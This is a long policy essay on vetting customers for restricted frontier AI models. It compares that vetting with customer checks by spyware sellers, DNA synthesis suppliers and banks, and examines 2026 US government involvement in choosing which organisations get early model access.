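Better detection can raise reported misuse even when actual misuse stays the same. Suppose 1,000 customers misuse a model each year. If the developer catches 100 of them one year and 300 the next because it improved its monitoring, reported misuse triples. A developer that monitors less carefully will report fewer cases and appear to have less of a problem.

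A developer could estimate how many abusive accounts it misses by comparing two detection methods. Suppose automatic filters find 600 abusive accounts, investigators find 200, and 100 appear on both lists. The filters caught half of the accounts the investigators found, so if they catch half of all abusive accounts, the total is about 1,200. Together the two methods found 700, leaving about 500 undetected. But this works only if the methods are independent. A careful attacker who avoids the filters probably avoids the investigators too, and the true total would then be higher.

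The lack of reported attacks by Mythos buyers is weak evidence for the same reasons. Suppose all of the roughly 200 organisations invited to Glasswing had used the model and the developer had detected no misuse. Even if the developer caught every case, a true misuse rate of 1.5% would produce that result about one time in 20. If it caught only half of the buyers who misused the model, a rate of 3%, or six organisations in 200, would produce that result equally often.

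## How well do other industries vet dangerous customers?

Restricted access to AI models is too new to show how often vetting fails. Spyware companies have served governments, custom DNA suppliers have served laboratories, and banks have served the public for much longer. In each industry, a bad customer mostly hurts people other than the buyer and seller. Spyware companies largely police themselves, DNA suppliers have mostly followed voluntary standards, and banks are legally required to check their customers.

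### Spyware

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, a program that takes over a phone. It can copy files, record calls and track the phone's location, and some versions can infect a phone without the owner touching anything.

NSO Group says it sells only to governments it has checked. According to its *NSO Transparency Report*, it evaluates every prospective customer before signing a contract, trains customers in human rights, and can end a contract if it confirms misuse. Customers must promise to use Pegasus only against crime and terrorism and to report any misuse immediately. NSO says it can suspend customers who break this promise, and has done so. These written requirements are much like those OpenAI and Anthropic set for their buyers.

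Customers still used Pegasus against people who were neither criminals nor terrorists. Engadget's *Meta wins more than $167 million in damages from spyware maker* reports that a 2019 campaign through WhatsApp targeted more than 1,400 people in 20 countries, including journalists and human rights activists. *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus* (Smalley, 2026) reports that someone used Pegasus at least 226 times between June 2020 and November 2021 against staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet. The attacks became more frequent just before El Faro published major investigations.

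In January 2026, Britain's High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay £3 million to Ghanem Al-Masarir, a satirist living in London. Computer Weekly's *Saudi Arabia ordered to pay £3m to UK dissident* reports that the judge found a compelling basis for concluding that the Saudi state or its agents were behind the hacking of his iPhones with Pegasus. According to Computer Weekly, Saudi Arabia bought Pegasus in 2017, though NSO refuses to confirm or deny the sale.

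Some of NSO's customers with the worst records seem to have paid a lot. Haaretz reported in 2018 that the Saudi deal was worth $55 million. In 2021, Mexico's government said that its predecessors had spent $61 million on Pegasus, and investigators have documented the spyware's use against Mexican journalists and dissidents. This fits the worry that the highest payers are dangerous, but two cases can't establish a pattern. NSO keeps most of its prices secret, so outsiders can't check whether customers with clean records paid less. A government that pays for more targets will also leave more traces for investigators to find, even if it is no more abusive per target than a smaller customer.

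### Can a spyware company afford to refuse?

A company with only a few large customers loses a large share of its revenue each time it refuses one. Suppose a spyware company has 20 customers who each pay $10 million a year, and fixed costs of $180 million a year. Its annual profit is $20 million, but dropping three abusive governments would turn that into a $10 million loss. An AI developer with thousands of customers can drop three with little effect on its profit, unless one of them is a very large company.

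NSO reported that in 2024 it turned down more than $20 million of new business over human rights concerns and investigated three cases of possible misuse. It cut off one customer and gave extra training and monitoring to another. For 2022 and 2023, it reported suspending or cutting off six government customers and losing revenue as a result. If these figures are accurate, a company that depends on sales can still refuse some. But NSO didn't name the customers, so outsiders can't tell whether it dropped the worst ones or only those that had become embarrassing.

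NSO has now stopped publishing even these figures. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026) points out in *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims* that the company's report for 2025 left out how many customers it had rejected, investigated, suspended or terminated. NSO released the report while it was trying to enter the American market, when buyers and regulators had more reason than usual to want the numbers.

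Outside checks on NSO have been weak for years. In May 2021, Amnesty International (2021) said it was unclear whether NSO's promised audits had begun or would be independent. It also argued that NSO could publish details of its vetting process. NSO later did not answer investors' due-diligence questions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *NSO Group did not respond to investor guide on high risk technologies*.

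### Who paid for NSO's bad sales?

The people whose phones Pegasus infected bore most of the harm, but they have had little success suing NSO. El Faro journalists asked a federal court in California to make NSO name the customer that ordered the attacks. A judge dismissed their case on 30 September 2026 because they had not shown that it belonged in a California court. In *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*, their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute announced that they would appeal.

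Meta did better, partly because NSO had used its servers. NSO argued that it wasn't responsible because its government customers choose the targets, which resembles Ball's comparison of AI developers with phone companies. Engadget's *Judge finds spyware-maker NSO Group liable for attacks on WhatsApp users* reports that the judge found NSO had broken American hacking law because its software sent messages through WhatsApp's servers to infect phones. NSO was liable for how its product worked, so the court didn't have to decide whether it had vetted its customers carelessly. The ruling therefore gives a spyware company little reason to vet its customers better.

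A jury awarded Meta $444,719 for its losses and about $167 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the judge thought the punitive damages excessive and cut them to about $4 million, but also barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. The final total is about $3,200 for each of the 1,400 targets, and the award went to Meta instead of them. A seller that earned $55 million from a single customer could treat the award as a business expense.

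The ban has been hard to enforce. In June 2026, Meta accused NSO of breaking it by sending malicious links to fewer than ten people, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon (Mint, *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*). In October the judge declined to hold NSO in contempt because Meta hadn't provided clear and convincing evidence. *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Meta relied on one engineer's testimony and chose to limit the detail it gave the court. AI developers could face the same problem, because the details that would prove an attack may also show attackers how the developer detects them.

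US sanctions came closer to punishing NSO for its choice of customers. In 2021 the government put NSO on the Entity List, which bars American companies from supplying it with technology. Officials said foreign governments were using commercial spyware to track their critics. NSO has tried without success to get off the list.

But punishing one seller doesn't remove the demand, and a government that NSO turns away can try a rival. In 2021 the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, found both NSO's Pegasus and a rival's program, Predator, on the phone of an exiled Egyptian politician, and concluded that two different governments had put them there.

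### Synthetic DNA

A laboratory that needs a piece of DNA usually sends the sequence as text to a supplier, which makes the molecule and ships it. Nearly all orders are for useful work such as developing vaccines and diagnostic tests, but someone could also order genetic material from a dangerous virus. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Mehta and Hopkins, 2026) describes a 2006 case in which a buyer obtained a fragment of smallpox DNA from a supplier that had not vetted the purchase properly.

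Careful suppliers of synthetic DNA check both the order and the customer. Software compares the order with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If it finds a sequence of concern, meaning one that could help someone build a dangerous biological agent, staff check who the customer is and why they want it. Screening orders this way means suppliers don't have to investigate most customers. Wybitul proposes a similar approach for AI models, in which users would need to show credentials only when they ask a sensitive question.

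*Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis* (Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian, 2026) compares four sets of rules issued in 2024 by the US government, the British government, the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (an industry group) and the International Organization for Standardization. Under all four, suppliers should verify every customer's identity and check that anyone who orders a sequence of concern is a legitimate customer with a legitimate use. The British and industry rules also call for a government ID for these orders, but the other two don't mention it.

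Intended use is difficult to judge in biology too. Suppliers ask for a written description, but customers often write only "research purposes". Even a full description may not help the reviewer. Carter and colleagues describe a workshop participant with a doctorate in biomedical engineering who struggled to assess orders involving several organisms, because an expert on one pathogen may know little about another. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* notes that suppliers also set their own criteria for filling orders, so their decisions can be inconsistent. A customer refused by one supplier may therefore be able to buy from another.

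Suppliers can instead rely on the customer's institution. A biosafety officer who has already approved a project can sign the order form, so the supplier doesn't have to evaluate the science. But the supplier may struggle to reach the officer, and Carter and colleagues heard of well-established, highly reputable laboratories with no formal approval process. Suppliers also told them that scientists in parts of sub-Saharan Africa often use personal email addresses, even when they work at well-known universities. A supplier that rejects personal addresses would turn those scientists away, and an impostor who obtained a university account could still pass.

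### Who pays to screen DNA?

DNA suppliers pay for screening themselves, and a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* cites a cost of £0.95 per gene-length order for checking customers' legitimacy. That would be almost 5% of a £20 order but only 0.2% of a £500 order, so the check takes up a larger share of the price as DNA gets cheaper. According to *Enhancing Gene Synthesis Security*, many respondents to the US government's request for comments on its guidance said that the biggest expense was paying experts to review harmless orders that the software had flagged.

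Lost customers may matter more than the cost of the checks. Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, writes in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening delays orders and sometimes means turning down revenue. He warns that a competitor that doesn't screen may win the order. He may be right, though he has a commercial interest in making his competitors bear the same costs.

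If a dangerous order leads to an outbreak, the harm falls mainly on the people who get ill. The supplier would suffer little unless somebody traced the order back to it and could hold it responsible.

The industry's consortium standardised screening partly to stop buyers from trying one supplier after another. According to Mehta and Hopkins, major suppliers commonly screened orders by 2024, but smaller ones did so inconsistently. Tests of compliance have been discouraging. In one test, reported by Massachusetts Institute of Technology researchers in 2024, 36 of 38 suppliers shipped fragments of the 1918 influenza virus. Some of those suppliers may have had checks, but the result shows that joining a consortium or promising to screen is weak evidence that a supplier's screening works.

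Sentinel Bio, which funds work on DNA security, has proposed targets for 2030. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) calls for more than 80% of companies to screen orders and customers, and 90% to correctly identify sequences of concern in realistic tests. It also calls for keeping criminals from learning which companies are lax.

That secrecy matters because a malicious buyer who knew which 20% of suppliers didn't screen would go straight to one of them. If he had to guess, he would have only a 20% chance of finding one on the first attempt, but a 49% chance within three. Refusals alone would only slow him down, but if suppliers also reported suspicious orders to the police, each wrong guess could get him caught.

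### Rules for DNA suppliers

Governments are starting to replace voluntary standards with binding rules, but most of these are incomplete or not yet in force:

| Place | What the rules require | Who must comply | Status in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Screening of orders and customers, with government tests | Buyers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers that sell to them | Issued on 5 November; full force in October 2027 |
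| United Kingdom | Screening of orders and customers | Nobody, because it is guidance | Published in October 2024 |
| European Union | Screening, with audits and fines of up to 5% of worldwide revenue | All businesses that make or sell synthetic DNA or RNA in the EU | Proposed; adoption expected in 2027 |
| New Zealand | Screening, with details left to regulators | Suppliers, including private ones | Bill stalled over its rules on genetically modified organisms |

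China has no national screening policy, but BGI and some other large Chinese suppliers have joined the industry consortium and say they follow its standards.

Under the new American DNA screening policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, will verify the screening tools and test suppliers by trying to get past their checks. Until now the government has relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers will have to screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

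The policy puts much of the pressure on buyers. A university that uses an unapproved supplier could lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. Universities therefore have a strong reason to avoid lax suppliers, even cheaper ones. But the policy doesn't cover private companies, privately funded laboratories or individuals. A malicious buyer without a federal grant can still look for a supplier that serves only private customers and skips the checks.

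Bills in both houses of Congress would extend gene synthesis screening to the whole market. AEI's *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech* says the Senate bill would also require audits and tests that imitate an attacker. In June, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to require screening, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*. They wanted the same rules for every manufacturer, even though many already screened voluntarily. That argument seems to apply to companies that sell restricted AI models too.

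### Banks

Banks have much stricter legal duties than DNA suppliers or spyware companies. When someone opens an account, the bank collects details such as a name, address and date of birth and checks them against documents or other records. It then does due diligence to learn what the customer does and what kind of payments to expect. If the customer is a company, the bank usually has to find out who really owns it. After that, the bank monitors the account. If a café that said it would take in $2,000 a day starts depositing $50,000 in cash, the bank should ask why, and in many countries must report any suspicions to the authorities.

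Government supervisors inspect how banks check their customers and can impose large penalties. In October 2024, TD Bank pleaded guilty to money-laundering offences in the United States and agreed to pay about $3 billion. Prosecutors said three criminal networks had moved more than $670 million through its accounts, and that the bank had left $18.3 trillion of transactions unmonitored over about six years. They also said executives had kept the compliance budget flat while the bank grew. The penalty was over four times the amount the networks had moved, so careless vetting did not pay off for the bank. But supervisors took years to uncover a failure on that scale, even though they have far more power over banks than anyone has over NSO's vetting.

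The checks cost small banks proportionally more. In 2020 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks. It found that complying with the main anti-money-laundering law cost the three smallest about 2% of their operating expenses and the three largest less than 1%.

Anti-money-laundering rules have poor results, measured by the money governments seize. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime estimated in 2011 that criminals laundered about $1.6 trillion a year, and that governments probably seized or froze about 0.2% of the money laundered through the financial system, which would be roughly $3 billion. Ronald Pol's *Anti-money laundering: The world's least effective policy experiment?* (2020) estimated that compliance cost more than a hundred times as much as governments recovered from criminals.

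Those comparisons are probably too harsh on the banks. They count what governments seized, but not the crimes that people gave up because they couldn't safely bank the proceeds. Investigators also use bank records to convict criminals whose money they never find. The total amount laundered is also a rough guess, because successful laundering goes undetected. The evidence supports only the conclusion that even compulsory checks, with real penalties, leave most criminal money untouched.

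Honest customers also lose accounts, a problem that bankers call de-risking. In its 2023 strategy on de-risking, the US Treasury named small money-transfer companies, charities working in dangerous countries and small foreign banks among the customers most affected. A bank can save money by closing a charity's account even if it doesn't suspect the charity of anything. For example, the account might earn $500 a year while the extra checks cost $2,000, and keeping it also carries the risk of a fine. Customers who lose their accounts may have to use cash or informal money-transfer networks, which banks can't monitor. Criminals can do the same, or look for a bank with weaker controls.

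### What carries over to model access

A developer that hosts its model is more like a bank than a DNA supplier, because it can monitor its customers and close their accounts. A DNA supplier can't take back DNA it has shipped or see how customers use it.

But a seller that can switch off a customer still has to find out about the misuse. NSO could suspend its customers, yet outsiders such as WhatsApp and the Citizen Lab exposed the best-known attacks. A developer that lets a testing firm use relaxed filters, and keeps no records of that use, could likewise depend on victims to tell it when to cut the firm off. TD Bank shows that even a seller with full records can fail if it doesn't pay enough people to review them.

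Refused buyers are a bigger problem for AI developers than for banks. A launderer who can't find a bank has to use cash or something else that is slower or riskier, but a criminal who can't get Mythos can try a rival company's model or download an open one that nobody monitors. In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, vetting refused 90 malicious ones. If 60 of them found another model that was good enough, vetting kept only 30 from getting what they wanted, and it still refused 495 honest applicants.

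The DNA industry's rough equivalent to open models is the benchtop synthesizer, a machine that makes DNA inside the customer's own laboratory, so no outside supplier sees the order. Under the new American policy, these machines must not run any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, with limited exceptions for working offline. A similar rule for open models would be much harder to enforce, because they aren't physical objects that someone has to build and sell.

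Developers could warn one another about applicants they have refused for fraud. American banks may already share suspicions of money laundering, and a law protects them from lawsuits when they do. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* argues for similar protection for DNA suppliers. But if OpenAI wrongly refused Calder Row, the invented testing firm in Leeds, because of a mix-up over a director's name, a shared list could shut the firm out of every advanced model. A fair system would share the evidence of fraud, not just the refusal, and let the firm challenge it.

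Like DNA suppliers, AI developers also compete to make buying easy for customers. Common minimum rules would stop a developer from winning business by asking fewer questions, but they could also entrench the largest companies. Mehta and Hopkins raise this concern about DNA, and suggest that independent screening companies would spare small suppliers the cost of building their own systems. A small AI developer could likewise buy identity checks from a company such as Persona, which OpenAI uses, but the developer would still need experts to judge whether a penetration tester's or biologist's plans made sense.

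The most useful practice to copy is probably outside testing. NSO's customer review sounded thorough, and the DNA suppliers that shipped influenza fragments may have believed in their own screening. An independent body could submit applications from invented security firms to AI developers and publish how many each developer approved. It would also have to include honest but unusual applicants, such as a self-taught tester or a laboratory in Nairobi, because a developer could otherwise score well by refusing almost everyone. Large customers could then agree to buy only from developers that pass, much as the American DNA policy requires universities to choose approved suppliers.

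## What changes when the government approves the customers?

Governments tell banks how to check their customers but usually let the banks decide whom to serve. Since June 2026, the US government has gone further with frontier models by taking part in choosing the customers. It has used both requests and orders, so people disagree about whether developers are still free to refuse.

### The executive order

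President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists the order's aims as strengthening cybersecurity, protecting critical infrastructure and keeping the United States ahead in AI.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) provides for access in stages. Agencies develop classified tests of a model's hacking ability, and the director of the National Security Agency decides whether the model is dangerous enough to count as a "covered frontier model". Its developer may then volunteer to give the government access for up to 30 days before anyone else outside the company gets it. The developer and the government together select "trusted partners", who get the model early.

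The order sets no criteria for choosing trusted partners. It states only that early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. A bank, a water company and a chipmaker could all claim to fit that purpose. In the same order, Trump told the Department of Homeland Security to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. An auction would shut out these buyers, so the government could correct one of the worst faults of selling by price by following this instruction.

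The section on frontier models in Trump's order doesn't authorise any mandatory licence or approval before release. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, so a hospital left off the list couldn't sue under it.

### Eighteen days in June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to deny both models to "any foreign national, whether inside the US or outside" (Combs, 2026, *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6*). According to the Al Habtoor Research Centre, the ban covered Anthropic's own non-American employees. American export law generally treats giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which may explain why the order included foreign nationals in the US.

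Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. It probably had no quick way to exclude only foreigners, because a developer that sells through an interface usually knows which company holds an account but not the citizenship of each employee. *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (Axios, 2026) cites a report in which the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

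The two sides disagreed about whether the models were safe to release, and outsiders can't settle this without the government's evidence. Anthropic said that Commerce had cited only a vague risk that someone could compromise the models, and that it had not received details of even a limited jailbreak that had led to harm. At least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government to express concern. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of recklessness over Fable 5, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

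Mythos 5 became available again to selected American organisations on 26 June. Four days later, the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on both models. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised this reversal as part of a volatile approach to powerful AI.

Insurance Journal (2026) wrote that the administration had moved to create the licensing regime that the executive order disclaimed. That fairly describes the effect, but the order's disclaimer is narrower than the criticism suggests. Trump disclaimed a licensing requirement only under the section on frontier models and left agencies' existing legal powers untouched. Commerce acted through export controls, so it could switch off a model without contradicting the order. A developer reading the order for reassurance would have overlooked the most important power,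 export controls.

### OpenAI gets a request

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. Instead, it opened its new models, led by GPT-5.6 Sol, to about 20 customers. It said the government had asked for a limited preview with "trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government". This wording doesn't establish whether officials approved each name, struck some off, or only received the list.

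Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the limited launch "bad news" and said the company was trying to reach general availability as fast as it could. OpenAI described the preview as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". The company already sold its cybersecurity models through restricted access, so it didn't object to restriction itself. But in April it had said that deciding centrally who gets to defend themselves was inappropriate, and a single government list would centralize that decision more than anything Anthropic had done.

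The delay was short. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had approved a broad launch by OpenAI. That was 12 days after the preview began, almost the same as the 13-day head start that Google later gave its own partners with Gemini 4 Argon. A wait of that length was no great hardship, so the bigger worry for a developer was not knowing in advance how long it would last.

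The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the June order against Anthropic made later requests voluntary "in name only". The timing makes this plausible, since OpenAI received its request within two weeks of officials switching off a competitor's best model. But the evidence is circumstantial, because OpenAI did not say that anyone had threatened it, and it had its own reasons for wanting good relations with the government. TechTarget similarly suggested that companies that hold or want federal contracts may volunteer for fear of losing business, even if no official mentions it.

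### Who makes the decision?

On 17 July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported, citing two unnamed people familiar with the matter, that the administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models. One said programmes such as Glasswing and Daybreak would in future need explicit government approval for their partners.

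A White House official denied this, telling CNBC that the government doesn't approve releases, that testing and meetings are voluntary, and that decisions on timing and scope "rest entirely with the companies".

These accounts differ less than they seem to. If a developer sends officials 30 names and drops the five they object to, the developer has formally made every decision, but the officials have still determined who gets the model. The best evidence of the officials' influence comes from the companies' own statements, not from the anonymous sources. Enikos.gr's *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν* reports that when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations in September, it said it was coordinating with the government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad.

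The official position also makes a refusal hard to challenge. A rejected buyer who complains to the developer may hear that the government objected. If the buyer then complains to the government, officials can answer that the developer decides.

### GOLD EAGLE is a different programme

The same week as CNBC's report, the White House launched GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software flaws. One of CNBC's sources said the clearinghouse would put the White House in charge of "greenlighting" companies for new models. A day later, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) presented the government's control over access as fact, although CNBC had attributed the claim to unnamed sources and printed the denial.

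The executive order treats the clearinghouse and the selection of trusted partners separately:

| | GOLD EAGLE | Trusted-partner list |
|---|---|---|
| Basis in the order | Section 2(d) | Section 3(b)(iii) |
| Purpose | Coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm them and distribute repairs | Choose who gets early access to covered models |
| Who is involved | The Treasury, the Department of War and the cybersecurity agency CISA, with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure | Developers and the government, which select the partners together |
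| What is public | Its purpose and the agencies in charge | Neither the members nor the criteria |

K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) dates Gold Eagle's launch to 14 July and describes the clearinghouse as a way to find, confirm and repair flaws across critical infrastructure. The White House's *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Unprecedented Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026) says open-source partners helped build it.

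A volunteer who maintains a widely used program could learn of a confirmed flaw from the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse, and get help distributing the repair, without ever using a frontier model. A company on the trusted-partner list gets the model itself and could use it to search its own code for unreported flaws. The two programmes may well share members, and officials could decide to merge them, but joining the clearinghouse is not evidence that a company has access to the latest model.

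### Rules that applicants can't read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August, as the order required. It wouldn't disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would use it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). It then showed the framework to selected technology companies. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers were mostly left out, and that a coalition of more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework.

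Would-be buyers were no better informed. In September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that a place on the trusted-partner list might be one of the most sought-after in corporate America, and that the criteria were unclear to people outside the administration. Companies that apply for Anthropic's Red Team Access can read which certificates and references count, but those that want to be trusted partners don't know whether they need a certificate, a large customer base or political connections.

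Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued for them. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case, and Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review* quotes the group's description of a "secret de facto regulatory regime". In September the group narrowed its request to the framework, the documents naming the trusted partners, the terms for joining GOLD EAGLE, and the legal authority for both programmes.

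On 30 October the government refused to release any of it. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that officials had found 30 records totalling 60 pages. One was the framework, a seven-page document dated 31 July. The government cited exemptions for classified information, material that other laws keep secret, and privileged internal documents. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

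Some secrecy is reasonable. Publishing the test scores that make a model "covered" would show foreign developers what American agencies worry about, and naming every partner would show attackers whose accounts to steal. But neither reason justifies hiding what an applicant must prove. Anthropic publishes its requirements even for teams that test power grids by attacking them, where a mistake could be worse than almost anywhere else.

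### Changes in the autumn

The government's most visible role in approving individual buyers is now in Anthropic's programme. Since 6 October, the US government has taken part in every review for Specialized Access, the tier for testing critical systems. Government review suits this tier because there should be few applicants, and agencies that protect power grids can help confirm that a team has permission to attack one. But Anthropic sets no target for how long these decisions take, so teams can't plan their work around a decision date.

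The wider policy moved towards self-regulation. On 29 September, Trump and six technology companies signed an accord on safety controls, audits and board oversight, and in October he created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate policy and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). The libertarian Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* praised the flexibility of the companies' commitments but complained that they leave unclear when, how and on what grounds the government can intervene.

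Officials met the companies again on 3 December and set deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. These milestones concern the developers' conduct and don't give customers any criteria to meet or anyone to appeal to after a refusal.

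### What a government can add

A government may know things about a customer that aren't in the documents a developer has to rely on. Suppose Calder Row, the invented testing firm in Leeds, had real certificates and satisfied clients, but one of its directors secretly worked for a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic would have little chance of discovering this, but an American agency might already have a file on him.

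In the earlier example of 10,000 applicants, ordinary vetting approved 9,405 honest applicants and ten malicious ones. If the government recognised four of those ten and wrongly flagged one honest applicant in 1,000, the developer could refuse the four but would also turn away about nine honest customers. If the government wrongly flagged one in 20, the developer would turn away about 470. The government's intelligence is therefore very useful if it is accurate, but the developer usually can't check whether it is.

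The government could share intelligence without controlling the list, however, by warning a developer about particular buyers and leaving the decisions to the developer. The argument for requiring government approval is that a developer might ignore a warning about a customer that pays it $10 million a year. The government has no sales target and loses no revenue when a bank is refused.

The government can also apply one decision to every American developer. Under separate company programmes, a buyer that Anthropic turns away can apply to OpenAI. A government decision would prevent this, but any mistake would also apply to every developer, as it would with a shared list of refusals.

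A further argument is that only the government can make full use of a head start with a new model, because a developer can't patch an army's computers. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American agencies had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior official said the government wanted to secure American systems first.

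A U.S. government approval list doesn't cover models made in other countries. CNBC reported that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July, had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6.

### Nationality as a stand-in for risk

The June directive covered foreign nationals, so it treated a British hospital engineer and a Russian spy as the same kind of customer. It didn't cover American criminals, but they also lost access when Anthropic switched the models off.

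Suppose 1,000 foreign users have access and five of them intend to misuse it. A ban on all foreigners stops those five and excludes 995 others. The ban stops fewer than five if some of them use stolen American credentials or work through an American company. The state-backed group that ran the GTG-1002 operation had already posed as legitimate security firms, so pretending to be American would not have been much harder.

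The ban also cut off defenders Anthropic had chosen, because the company had recently extended access to organisations in other countries (Paul, Weiss, 2026). This can hurt Americans too, since they rely on software made abroad. If a German company makes the control system for an American water plant, the plant is safer when the company's engineers can find flaws in the system.

A government weighs these effects differently from a neutral judge. For example, one applicant might protect a million Americans, while another might protect 500,000 Americans and five million people abroad. If there is only one place, a US government that counts only its own citizens would pick the first, even though the second is much better when everyone counts. Approval by such a government therefore accounts for some externalities but leaves out losses to people in other countries.

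The administration rejects the charge that its controls undermine its alliances. A State Department representative told The National, which published Combs's report, that American dominance in technology and the protection of critical technologies "are not mutually exclusive". Critics objected to how suddenly and secretively officials had acted. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, told Axios that officials had shown they would cut off foreign access to the best American models "arbitrarily and abruptly" (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* (Kerry, 2026) called for a more coherent and transparent policy. Even Sacks, who had attacked Anthropic's release two weeks earlier, warned against restricting access to advanced models, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides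 Trump's tech allies* (2026).

*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026) cites an 11 October Telegraph report that the administration had reversed the request about Britain. The reversal was good news for the institute, but a partner that loses and regains permission within weeks can't rely on having it next time.

### The risk of political favour

Officials may have no sales targets, but they have political and personal interests that could influence which customers they approve. The Center for American Progress, a critic of the administration, describes two hypothetical cases. In one, the administration secretly names the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leaves out the Democrats. In the other, a president holds back one company's model while approving one from a competitor in which his family has invested. The Center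 offers no evidence that either has happened.

The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February and had tried to designate it a "supply chain risk". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, sees the June events partly as the government singling out Anthropic to display its power. Officials also restricted OpenAI's model, though OpenAI wasn't in the same kind of dispute, which counts somewhat against this reading. But they gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI only a request, which could reflect hostility to Anthropic or simply the fact that Anthropic had already released its models and OpenAI had not. The Center for American Progress itself concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same.

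A government that approves customers may also be tempted to use that power in foreign policy. Leicht had expected the government to use its influence over access as leverage in trade talks. The missile seller studied by Jehiel and colleagues collected money from countries that feared a sale to someone else. A government could similarly ask an ally for concessions in return for adding it to the customer list or keeping its rival off. No public evidence shows that the government has done so.

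The Center for American Progress would let the president temporarily restrict a dangerous model, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. These checks would protect developers better than customers. A hospital supplier left off a list of approved customers needs a quicker and cheaper remedy, such as written reasons and a second review by someone who wasn't involved in the first.

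### Could lobbying replace price?

If a place on the trusted-partner list is valuable and nobody knows the criteria, companies have a reason to spend money lobbying officials. Places could then go to the companies that spend the most, much as they would in an auction. This argument is theoretical, since no published evidence shows that any company lobbied its way onto the list.

Suppose two companies want one place. A trading firm would gain V₁ from it and a maker of water-plant software would gain V₂. They spend x₁ and x₂ on lobbying, and each company's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Each will keep spending until another dollar adds less than a dollar to its expected gain. This leads to

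x₁ / x₂ = V₁ / V₂

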